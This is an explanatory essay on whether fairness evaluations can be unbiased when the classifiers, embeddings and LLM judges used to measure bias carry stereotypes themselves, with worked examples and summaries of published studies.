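# Can a fairness evaluation be unbiased when the models used to measure bias encode stereotypes?

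## The parts of a fairness evaluation and where stereotypes enter

A fairness evaluation tests whether an AI system treats, describes or depicts social groups differently. Researchers and companies run these evaluations on systems that write text, rank job applicants or generate images. These systems produce far more output than people can review, so evaluators often use a second trained model to label it. That model also learned from human text and images, so it may carry the same stereotypes the evaluators are trying to detect. Here, a stereotype is a learned association between a social group and a trait, role or value, which a person or a model applies to individuals regardless of the evidence about them.

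Suppose an evaluator asks an image generator for 100 pictures of doctors without specifying gender. A second model labels 70 of the pictures as men and 30 as women, and the evaluator reports that the generator shows too few women doctors.

The requests are the prompts. The generator is the system under test, the AI system whose fairness is being evaluated, and the 100 pictures are its outputs. The model that labels the pictures is the measuring model. To check its labels, the evaluator needs reference labels, which usually come from people and are treated as correct for the check. A metric turns the measuring model's labels into a number, here the share of women (30%), and a verdict is a judgement about the generator based on that number.

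*Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers on bias in image generators and found that most classify the people in the generated pictures, many of them with off-the-shelf models. "Gender" in these papers means how a depicted person looks to an observer, since generated people have no gender identity of their own.

The labelling step turns out to contain two jobs. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, generated 6,000 images with three generators. Two people labelled every image, and the team then ran seven automated detectors on the same set. Before a detector can sort people into men and women, it has to set aside pictures that do not show one identifiable person, and about one picture in eight did not. For each prompt, their metric takes the difference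 between the number of men and the number of women and divides it by the total. It then averages over prompts, so that 0 means an even split and 1 means that every prompt yields a single gender. (The 100 doctors would score 40/100, or 0.4.)

Based on human labels, the image generator Dreamlike Photoreal had a bias score of 0.631, the lowest of the three generators. One detector discarded every picture whose match with a gender fell below 90%, which removed 80.9% of the clear pictures. This raised Dreamlike's score to 0.801 and moved it from least biased to second most biased for the same set of pictures. Other detectors did much better, and the best of the seven stayed within 3% of the human-labelled score for all three generators. The size of the error therefore depends a good deal on which detector the evaluator picks.

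Discarding pictures that a model cannot label is still normal. *BiasIG* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses a model to label sex, race and age, and drops a picture if the model keeps returning "unknown". If this happens more often with one group, the evaluation undercounts that group.

A fairness evaluation needs a target to judge results against, and changing the target can reverse the verdict. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared generated pictures with US labour statistics, which put women at 22% of surgeons. A generator that draws 22 women among 100 surgeons matches that figure but is 28 percentage points short of an even split. The official statistics also need interpretation. "Cleaner" covers janitors (about 29% women) as well as maids and housekeepers (about 89%), and the paper used a weighted average of 46%. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith,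 Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) found that most studies in the field report a disparity, or a distance from some target, without a rule for how much is too much.

### How a stereotype gets into an embedding

Many measuring models turn each word, text or picture into an embedding, also called a representation. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, and similar items have embeddings that are close together.

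One widely used method for words, GloVe, begins by counting how often each word occurs near each other word in a large body of text. As Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, set it out, the method then adjusts the numbers until, for any two words *i* and *j*,

w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j ≈ log X_ij

Here X_ij is the (weighted) count of how often *j* occurs near *i*. The lists of numbers w_i and u_j represent the two words, the dot means "multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results", and b_i and c_j are corrections for each word. Words that appear near similar words therefore end up with similar numbers. If writers use "she" and "her" around "nurse" more than around "doctor", the numbers for "nurse" move closer to those for "woman", even if nobody writes that nurses are women.

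The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which two lists of numbers point:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine of the angle between two embeddings equals 1 when their directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers each, with "woman" at (3, 4), "man" at (4, 3), "nurse" at (5, 12) and "doctor" at (12, 5). The first two have length 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²) and the other two have length 13. For "nurse" and "woman" the cosine is (5 × 3 + 12 × 4) / (13 × 5) = 63/65, or about 0.97. For "nurse" and "man" it is (5 × 4 + 12 × 3) / 65 = 56/65, or about 0.86. For "doctor" the two results swap. The difference of about 0.11 measures the stereotype that associates nurses with women and doctors with men.

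Real embeddings show the same pattern. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) lists word pairs that an embedding produced to complete "she is to he as", including nurse and surgeon, and registered nurse and physician. For each of those two pairs, nine raters marked the analogy as biased and one as appropriate.

CLIP, an OpenAI model that appears throughout this literature, embeds pictures and text in a shared space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. Within each batch, training raises the cosine similarity of each picture with its own text and lowers it for every wrong pairing. With 32,768 pairs in a batch, there are about a billion wrong pairings. To use CLIP as a classifier, an evaluator embeds two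 captions, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", and gives each picture the label of the closer one. The training doesn't confine this comparison to the person's face, so a white coat, a stethoscope or a hospital corridor can also affect the result.

Brunet and colleagues came close to testing experimentally how much of the stereotype in word embeddings comes from the training data. They devised a way to predict how removing particular documents from the training text would change an embedding's gender association. Their predictions were very accurate on both Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles.

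For pictures, the evidence is a strong correlation. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) took 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "client", and computed the share of women in the training pictures whose captions mention each one. They then compared that share with how much closer CLIP places the category to pictures of women than to pictures of men. A linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation in one CLIP model's associations, depending on which pictures they used to test it. They did not retrain CLIP on altered data to check whether the training data causes these associations, and roughly a third of the variation remains unexplained.

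### The embedding as the thing measured, and as the instrument

Whether a stereotype in an embedding counts as a finding or as an error depends on the embedding's place in the evaluation.

Some evaluations study the embedding itself. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) audits embedding models for recommendation systems in hiring. For each of 28 professions, it computes the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies. A lower average counts as more gender bias because the model places men and women in the same job further apart. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) trained separate embeddings on Twitter posts from US states and 99 countries and correlated their gender associations with statistics on real gender gaps. Both studies aim to detect stereotypes, so removing them from the Twitter embeddings beforehand would have removed what the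 second study needed to measure.

The two-number embedding can serve as the measuring model for the 100 doctors. A picture of a woman doctor contains cues of both kinds. If its embedding were the sum of "woman" (3, 4) and "doctor" (12, 5), it would be (15, 9), which has a cosine of 0.93 with "woman" and 0.99 with "man", so the measuring model would label her a man. The evaluation would then count a picture of a woman as evidence that the generator draws men.

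Real picture embeddings do not add up this neatly, but something similar happens. Girrbach and colleagues built a gender classifier to label the people in the training pictures, and tested it on 648 images that two people had also labelled. It never labelled a man as a woman or a woman as a man, but it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when most of the person was out of sight and the annotators had answered "unclear".

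DeepFace, a free face-analysis tool that many evaluators use, is a less reassuring case. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated faces from prompts that named a gender and, in most cases, a trait, cropped the pictures to the face, and checked whether classifiers recovered the gender in the prompt. On faces that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated from prompts without a trait, DeepFace correctly classified 99.6% of the men and 51.1% of the women. It recognised 64.0% of women whose prompt included "intelligent" and 18.5% of those whose prompt included "unintelligent", while its accuracy on men stayed at 98.5% or above throughout. Another classifier, FairFace, recognised at least 91.3% of the women under every adjective on the same pictures, so the pictures mostly contained the information needed, and DeepFace failed to use it. The generator could still have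 drawn the "unintelligent" women with less feminine faces, and the reference labels would not show this because they came from the prompts rather than from human judgement.

It is harder to say how far this distorts published results. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) labelled 15,000 generated pictures of hospital staff by hand and found no male nurses among those from the generator Stable Diffusion XL. Gupta and Brown, who used DeepFace, reported that 40% of the same generator's nurses were men. The difference may not be entirely due to DeepFace, because the two teams also used different prompts and image sizes. Gupta and Brown also checked 50 pictures by eye, and DeepFace's labels matched the reviewer's on 48. If DeepFace had missed women as often as it did on Doh and colleagues' cropped faces, the labels should have differed on roughly a dozen of the 50.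 But those pictures were spread over 20 occupations, so they can have included only a few nurses.

The same model can also be part of both the system being tested and the tool that measures its bias. Smith and colleagues point out that image generators often use CLIP, or a model like it, to encode the prompt. If that model places "doctor" near "man", the encoded prompt biases the generator toward drawing men. If an evaluator then labels the pictures with CLIP, the same association can affect the labels, and the labels alone cannot show how much of the measured bias came from the generator and how much from the labeling.

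A good measuring model can still encode stereotypes. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested whether language models guess a person's gender from irrelevant surroundings, such as a flower shop the person walked past, and found that female-coded surroundings raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. The researchers chose 124 things that people associate with women or with men and checked them against the associations in a GloVe embedding, which matched every choice. The embedding's stereotypes were useful for this check. They labelled the answers by matching keywords, so the embedding did not affect which answers counted as "female". A measuring model becomes a problem when it uses a stereotype to fill in a fact about a particular person.

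### Two senses of "bias"

The word "bias" has so far meant a social stereotype or the skewed output that results from one. Statisticians use it for something else. In their sense, as *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) defines it, bias is the difference between the expected value of an estimate and the true value:

statistical bias = (average estimate over many repetitions) − (true value)

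Suppose the generator draws women in 40% of its doctor pictures, but the evaluation, repeated many times with fresh pictures, reports 30% on average. The evaluation's statistical bias is −10 percentage points. Separately, with 100 pictures, chance can easily make a share near one half come out about 10 points too high or too low. More pictures reduce this random error, but if the measuring model keeps mistaking women doctors for men, a million pictures will still give about 30%.

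People often conflate the two senses of "bias". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that "gender bias" can refer to a statistical error and also to an algorithm that amplifies existing discrimination. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) avoids this by using "bias" for the technical fact and "fairness" for the moral judgement about it. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) separate the two senses with an example. Courts often measure crime by arrests, which introduces a statistical bias if police arrest some groups more readily for the same conduct. If someone could measure crime perfectly, the statistical bias would disappear, but the figures would still reflect an unequal society, including its decisions about what to define as a crime.

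A statistically unbiased evaluation can report a strong stereotype if the generator really does draw nearly all doctors as men. An evaluation can also use a measuring model full of stereotypes and still get the overall share of men right, if the model happens to mislabel equal numbers of women and men.

The question of whether a fairness evaluation can be unbiased when its measuring models encode stereotypes has two meanings. In the statistical sense, an evaluation is unbiased if it gives, on average, the result that correct labels would give. Whether it can do so depends on the measuring model's errors, and above all on whether they differ between groups, which evaluators can test.

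In the social sense of "unbiased", the question is whether the evaluation can be free of stereotypes, including in its definitions, reference labels and target. *Position* (2025), which treats the evaluation of generative AI as a social-science measurement problem, separates the concept evaluators care about from the precise definition they adopt, and both from the instrument they build. Improving the instrument does not change the definition. A classifier that matched its reference labels on every picture could still be sorting everyone into two genders by appearance, and only 6 of the 36 papers in Wan and colleagues' survey considered more than two genders.

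## How errors that differ by group create or hide a gap

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 short stories about people from group A and 1,000 about people from group B, and a measuring model flags the stories that demean their main character. The evaluator reports the gap, which is the difference between the two groups' shares of flagged stories.

Three numbers per group determine what the evaluator will see. The true rate, b, is the share of stories that really are demeaning. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of demeaning stories that the measuring model flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless stories that it flags by mistake. The flagged stories are the demeaning ones it caught plus the harmless ones it got wrong, so

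observed rate = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

If both groups have the same three numbers, their observed rates are equal and the gap is zero, however poor the measuring model is. If only the true rates differ, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

observed gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% for both groups, the measured gap is 0.85 (TPR minus FPR) times the true gap, so a true gap of 8 percentage points is measured as 6.8. Error rates that are the same for both groups therefore shrink a real gap but cannot create one.

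Differential error, meaning error whose rate or direction differs between groups, can create a gap. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 stories about each group, and 200 in each set are demeaning. The measuring model catches 90% of the demeaning stories in both sets, but it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless stories about group A and 15% of those about group B, perhaps because its training text often mentioned group B near insults. It therefore flags 220 stories about group A (180 demeaning and 40 harmless), or 22%, and 300 about group B (180 demeaning and 120 harmless), or 30%. The evaluator reports that the chatbot demeans group B more often, although it demeans both groups at the same rate.

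Errors that differ by group can also hide a gap. Suppose 20% of the stories about group A and 28% of those about group B are demeaning. The measuring model handles group A as before. For group B, it wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless stories but catches 65% of the demeaning ones, perhaps because it learned to treat a demeaning role as normal for that group. Out of 1,000 stories about group B, it flags 182 of the 280 demeaning ones and 36 of the 720 harmless ones, or 21.8% in total, so the real gap of 8 points disappears from the measurement.

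| Case | Group | True rate | TPR | FPR | Observed rate | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from nothing | A | 20% | 90% | 5% | 22% | 94% |
| Gap from nothing | B | 20% | 90% | 15% | 30% | 86% |
| Hidden gap | A | 20% | 90% | 5% | 22% | 94% |
| Hidden gap | B | 28% | 65% | 5% | 21.8% | 86.6% |

A significance test would not reveal the first mistake, because with 1,000 stories per group, a difference of 8 points or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 evaluations.

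False positives matter most when the behaviour is rare, because the formula multiplies the FPR by 1 − b. If only 1% of the stories in each group were demeaning, the measuring model from the first case would flag 5.9% of the stories about group A and 15.8% of those about group B, and nearly all of those flags would be wrong.

Differential error could produce most of the gap in some published results. Gupta and Brown found 76.4% men against a baseline of 50%, and they argue that errors in DeepFace's labels could not plausibly explain this. But on faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Doh and colleagues found that DeepFace labelled 99.6% of the men and 48.9% of the women as men. At those rates, an even split would come out as 0.5 × 99.6% + 0.5 × 48.9%, or about 74% men. On faces from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, DeepFace recognised all the men and 76.5% of the women, so an even split would come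 out as about 62% men. Gupta and Brown also checked 50 pictures by eye, and the results suggest that DeepFace's error rate was much lower in their study. That check is better evidence against classifier error than the size of the gap is.

### High agreement does not rule this out

In both worked cases the measuring model labels about 90% of the stories correctly. Evaluators often cite a figure like this to justify using a measuring model, but it gives little information about the gap.

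Equal accuracy in each group would not rule out a false gap either. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) describes a system that sorts patients by urgency and is wrong about 15% of the time in every group. All its errors in one group are routine cases rated as urgent, while all its errors in another are emergencies rated as routine. Suppose a measuring model made errors like these on the chatbot's stories, with a true rate of 20% in both groups. If all its errors were false alarms for group A and misses for group B, the measured rates would be 35% and 5%. That is a gap of 30 points where none exists, even though the model would be 85% accurate for each group.

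Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how far this can go. Their main result limits how many human labels a judge can save, but they also define the error that a judge introduces into a score:

judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

Here p is the true positive rate and q is the true negative rate, which equals 1 − FPR. The first term is the share of outputs that the judge wrongly flags, and the second is the share that it misses. Their difference is the observed rate minus the true rate, so judge bias is the statistical bias of an evaluation that uses only the judge's labels. It is +2 points for group A and +10 for group B in the first worked case, and +2 for A and −6.2 for B in the second. The error in the gap is the difference between the two groups' judge biases, so it is zero only if those biases are equal.

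Agreement with the correct labels is a different quantity:

agreement = bp + (1 − b)q

Judge bias depends on how far false alarms and misses cancel out, which agreement doesn't capture because it depends only on the total number of errors. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with agreement r can have a judge bias of up to 1 − r in either direction, as long as the true rate lies between 1 − r and r. They conclude that a judge can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). Leading models often differ by a few percentage points at most, so the judge would need agreement above 99% on each model to rank them reliably.

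The same algebra applies when the two scores belong to two groups instead of two models. With 90% agreement in each group, the reported gap can be off by as much as 20 points, which happens when every error for one group is a false alarm and every error for the other is a miss. Most measuring models make both kinds of error in both groups, so the errors partly cancel. An evaluator who knows only the agreement rate can't tell how much they cancel.

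Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Models X and Y both get those 80 right, X gets five others right, and Y gets 15 others right, so their true scores are 85 and 95. If the evaluator scores them against the judge's answers, each model loses a point for every question it gets right and the judge gets wrong. X matches the judge on the 80 questions they both get right and the 15 they both get wrong, so it scores 95. Y matches on 80 and 5, so it scores 85.

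A judge can fully reverse a ranking only if each question has two possible answers and the models are right wherever the judge is right. Real models come close enough to these conditions for the ranking to be distorted. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B to judge the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ranking changed a great deal, even though the judge answered 79% of the questions correctly. In a fairness evaluation, the judge's mistakes may come from a stereotype. A system that avoids the stereotype would then lose points for correct answers, and the least stereotyped system could rank last.

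### When the measuring model shares the system's stereotypes

A model used to measure bias and the system it evaluates often learn from similar data, so both may have learned the same stereotypes. How this affects the result depends on what the measuring model has to decide.

When the measuring model labels a fact about a person, such as gender, a stereotype it shares with the system being evaluated tends to exaggerate the gap. For example, a classifier may mistake some of a generator's few women doctors for men. When the measuring model decides whether an output is acceptable, a shared stereotype tends to hide the gap, because the model passes the same outputs the system was prone to produce. This is one way the low TPR for group B in the second worked case could arise.

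There is good evidence that language models make the same mistakes, though most of it comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped, even when they came from different companies. When one model judged another, it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have chosen that answer itself. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

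Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, which is closer to a fairness evaluation. For a typical pair of models from different companies, one model's differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 with the other's. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings themselves, since an unusually high or low human rating shifts every model's difference in the same direction.

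Part of the overlap could simply reflect that good models agree because they are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to separate the two. They began with an earlier measure of similarity:

similarity = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The overlap is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will overlap on 82% of questions by chance (81% both right and 1% both wrong), and the formula subtracts this. The paper's own version also checks whether the two models chose the same wrong answer and how confident they were. The paper then used nine models as judges to mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with correlations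 between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller sibling Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, scored against the answer key, the smaller Qwen had got 41% right and Llama 51%.

The evidence that judges favour their own answers is weaker. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews the research and describes mixed results, including a test of 20 judges on answers of equal quality in which eight preferred their own and nine preferred the other model's. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were somewhat less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own model family. This result covers 7,489 decisions and adjusts for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate. But a judge can miss the same problems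 as the system it evaluates without favouring that system's answers.

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested stereotypes directly by asking 23 models from ten providers for about 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and the researchers recorded which other attributes the models added. They found 1,580 associations that appeared at least twice as often as expected. The 23 models and a panel of 247 people in the UK rated how harmful each association was on a five-point scale.

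A quarter of the associations that the panel considered harmful appeared in at least half of the models. The models' ratings broadly followed the panel's, with a correlation of 0.62. But the models rated stereotypes about income, education, employment, religion and several other attributes 0.13 to 0.31 points lower than the panel did, and stereotypes about gender 0.12 points higher. The models therefore underrated stereotypes about income, education and employment, which were among the attributes where they produced the most harmful associations.

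These differences are small on a five-point scale, and about 0.11 points of the underrating is general leniency, which would cancel out in a comparison between two kinds of stereotype. With the remaining error, a comparison of harm between gender stereotypes and the most underrated kind would be off by 0.43 points. The panel is also only one possible standard, since its members all lived in one country and about 90% were White.

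The pattern was similar for models from American, European and Chinese providers, so switching to another company's judge may not help. Adding a second judge may not help much either, because both may be wrong about the same outputs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that the judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. The study did not establish whether this came from shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

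### CLIP's labels for pictures of doctors

An acceptable accuracy figure can hide a large difference in error rates between groups, as a table in *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues, 2023) shows. The paper studied which word in a prompt makes an image generator draw mostly men. The team replaced the words of a prompt one at a time, generated new pictures and used CLIP to label the people in them as male or female. Their generator also uses CLIP, so they recognised that CLIP's labels might be biased and compared them with DeepFace's on 140 people cropped from pictures for "a respected doctor at the hospital" and variants of that prompt.

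DeepFace labelled 13 of the 140 as women. Lin and colleagues report that CLIP had a recall (true positive rate) of 0.92 for women and a precision of 0.36, which is the share of CLIP's "women" whom DeepFace also labelled as women. CLIP therefore labelled 33 people as women, including 12 of DeepFace's 13.

| | DeepFace: woman | DeepFace: man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP: woman | 12 | 21 | 33 |
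| CLIP: man | 1 | 106 | 107 |
| Total | 13 | 127 | 140 |

CLIP therefore labeled about 24% of the people as women, while DeepFace labeled 9% as women. The two classifiers agreed on 84% of the people, and Lin and colleagues concluded that CLIP was "largely unbiased" and that the bias came from the generator. Both classifiers do show that the generator draws mostly men as doctors, but CLIP's labels make the imbalance look considerably milder. Lyu and colleagues' bias score would be 0.81 with DeepFace's labels and 0.53 with CLIP's.

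CLIP's false positive rate in this table is 21 out of 127, or 16.5%. At that rate, it would classify about 17% of pictures as showing women in a set that contained none. In their main analysis, Lin and colleagues used CLIP to estimate the share of women for the original doctor prompt and got 16%.

A model that associates doctors with men would be expected to mistake women doctors for men, but CLIP mostly mistook men doctors for women. An evaluator who knew about the stereotype and guessed at a correction would have made the result worse. An earlier test on ordinary photographs had not revealed the problem, since CLIP labelled 98% of 162,770 celebrity photos correctly.

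The reference in this comparison was itself a classifier that often misses women. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that DeepFace got the gender right for only 81% of 40,000 generated images. If it recognised 51.1% of the women among the doctors, as it did on Doh and colleagues' faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the 13 women it found would imply about 25 women in the images. At its rate for Stable Diffusion 3.5, they would imply 17. Lin and colleagues used an older version of the generator, so these rates may not apply to their images. Still, some of the 21 people whom CLIP seemed to mislabel may have looked like women. The table shows that the two classifiers disagree mainly in one direction, but only human labels could show which of them is wrong.

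### When the errors are the same for everyone

Errors in reference labels can distort a comparison between groups even if the errors are spread evenly. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, using data on income, employment, health insurance, credit and toxic comments. They treated the existing labels as correct, then randomly flipped up to 30% of the test labels without changing the model. In separate experiments, they flipped training labels instead.

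Their main metric was calibration error, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 predictions made with 95% confidence, about 95 should be right. To compute the error for a group, they sorted its predictions into ten bands by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more predictions.

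For one income task, flipping 10% of the test labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. In every dataset, the smallest group's calibration error changed by a larger percentage than the largest group's, on average about 1.5 times as much.

Random label flips affect a simple gap in rates much less than they affect calibration error. Flipping 10% of labels gives every group a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, so on average a gap between two groups would shrink by a fifth and no new gap would appear. This doesn't hold for calibration error, so a level of label error that is tolerable for one fairness metric may be too high for another.

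Adebayo and colleagues attribute the difference to group size, since a few wrong labels affect a small group more. The size of the initial error may also contribute, because they report percentage changes, and the same absolute change is a larger percentage of a small initial error. They also caution that real label errors may harm training less than random flips do. Real errors could harm an evaluation more, however, because random flips don't reproduce errors that differ by group.

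## Bias tests based on distances between embeddings

Some fairness evaluations embed words, texts or pictures and compute a bias score from the distances between the embeddings, without labeling any outputs. Researchers developed these scores to study the embeddings themselves and later used them to measure what other systems produce. In that second use, a stereotype in the embeddings becomes a source of error.

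### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known score of this kind is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. People tend to be faster when a pairing fits a stereotype, such as male names with career words. WEAT replaces reaction time with the cosine similarity between word embeddings.

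The evaluator starts with four lists of words. Lists X and Y hold the words under test, for example jobs that people associate with men and jobs that they associate with women. Lists A and B hold anchor words that stand for the two groups, such as "man" and "he" in A, and "woman" and "she" in B. As Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) set out in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, each word *w* in X and Y then gets an association score:

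s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

A positive score means that the word is closer to the male anchors than to the female ones. This example uses the two-number embeddings from the first section, with "man" at (4, 3) and "woman" at (3, 4) as the only anchors. "Doctor" at (12, 5) scores 63/65 − 56/65, or 0.108, and "nurse" at (5, 12) scores −0.108. "Engineer" at (15, 8) scores 0.082, and "librarian" at (8, 15) scores −0.082.

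The effect size compares the two lists of jobs:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

With "doctor" and "engineer" in X and "nurse" and "librarian" in Y, the averages are 0.095 and −0.095 and the standard deviation is 0.096. That makes d about 1.98, just below its maximum of 2.

Finally, a permutation test checks whether chance could explain the result. It divides the same words into two equal lists in every possible way and counts how many divisions separate the lists at least as well as the original. Four words allow six divisions, and only the original separates them this well, so the p-value is 1/6, which is far too high to rule out chance. With eight words per list, there are 12,870 divisions, and the p-value can fall below 0.0001.

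Caliskan and colleagues used this method to reproduce a range of human biases with an embedding trained on web text. The test pairing flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words gave an effect size of 1.50, compared with 1.35 for the 32 people who took the original psychological test. The two figures aren't on the same scale, because the difference is divided by the spread across words in the first and by the spread across response times in the second.

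The effect size is also a poor measure of how strong a stereotype is. If all four jobs scored a tenth as much, d would still be 1.98, because the gap and the spread would shrink together. The effect size also depends on how the evaluator sorts the words. If "nurse" and "engineer" swap lists, both averages become zero and so does d, although no embedding has moved and each job still leans towards one gender or the other. WEAT would not detect an equal shift of all jobs towards the male anchors, since that raises both averages by the same amount.

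Schröder, Schulz and colleagues prove in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (2024) that WEAT can report no bias even when individual words are biased. They also find a case in the language model DistilBERT where the job titles that separated more clearly by gender had the lower effect size. They conclude that WEAT can confirm a suspected stereotype, but can't measure its strength or show that bias is absent.

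### The gender direction

Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose paper *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* supplied the nurse and surgeon analogy in the first section, used a single direction in the embedding space. They scaled every embedding to length 1, subtracted "she" from "he", and measured how far each word extends along the result:

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

In the small example, "man" and "woman" become (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), so the gender direction is (0.2, −0.2). "Doctor" becomes (12/13, 5/13) and scores 0.2 × 7/13, or 0.108, the same as its WEAT association score. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) shows that the two scores always match when each gender has one anchor word.

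To summarise a whole list of words that ought to be neutral, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined

Direct Bias = average of |cos(w, g)|^c

where *g* is the gender direction and *c* sets how strictly the score treats small associations. With *c* = 1, the four jobs have a Direct Bias of 0.34, however the evaluator sorts them. The absolute value stops opposite leanings from cancelling out, but it also discards which group each word leans towards. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, Brandon Smith and colleagues (2025) compared text from several language models with human text. The language models had similar Direct Bias scores. Scores that kept the direction told a different story, with human text leaning towards white men and text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leaning towards white women.

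Evaluators often combine several word pairs so that the result depends less on any one of them. They compute the difference between the two embeddings in each pair, then use the direction along which these differences vary most. A few unusual pairs can dominate that calculation. When Schröder and colleagues combined 25 pairs in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, the result mostly reflected two pairs that looked quite different from the rest.

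### The anchor words come from the same embedding

WEAT and the gender direction both treat the anchor words as fixed reference points. But the embedding learns the position of "woman" from the same text as the position of "nurse", so it reflects what writers say about women, including stereotypes. An evaluator who wants to know whether "nurse" is too close to "woman" can only measure from that position.

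The anchors also set the scale of the scores. Schröder and colleagues prove that, when all embeddings have length 1, the highest possible association score equals the distance between the average male anchor and the average female anchor. In the small example that distance is 0.28. A model that placed "man" and "woman" at almost the same point would give every job a score near zero, even if its embeddings for nurses, librarians and receptionists were close together. The distance varied a lot between the language models they tested, so a word's score in one model isn't comparable with its score in another.

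Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of anchor words affects bias scores. Using an embedding trained on Google News, they classified 320 professions as male or female with each of ten standard anchor pairs, such as "she" and "he". They measured agreement between the pairs with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For the WEAT and gender-direction scores, kappa was 0.45, and only about a quarter of the professions got the same label with all ten pairs. On a closely related score, "surgeon" was male when the anchors were "she" and "he", and female when they were "woman" and "man".

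Spelling also affected the scores. With "she" and "he" as anchors, "surgeon" leaned male but "surgeons" leaned female. Capitalising "gal" and "guy" changed so many results that kappa between the two versions was 0.03. Some of these reversals probably involve professions with scores near zero, where a tiny change flips the sign, so they are weaker evidence about strongly stereotyped jobs. But the scores also agreed poorly with the expected gender of animal names such as "hen" and "rooster", and of traits from a standard list of gender stereotypes, with average kappa between 0.17 and 0.42.

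The same study casts doubt on the famous analogies. To complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", the standard method subtracts "man" from "computer programmer", adds "woman" and looks for the nearest word. Because "man" and "woman" are close together, the result is close to "computer programmer". The method excludes words that appear in the question, so it returns a neighbour instead. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it returns "homemaker" because of word similarity, not a stereotype, although they don't claim that embeddings are free of bias.

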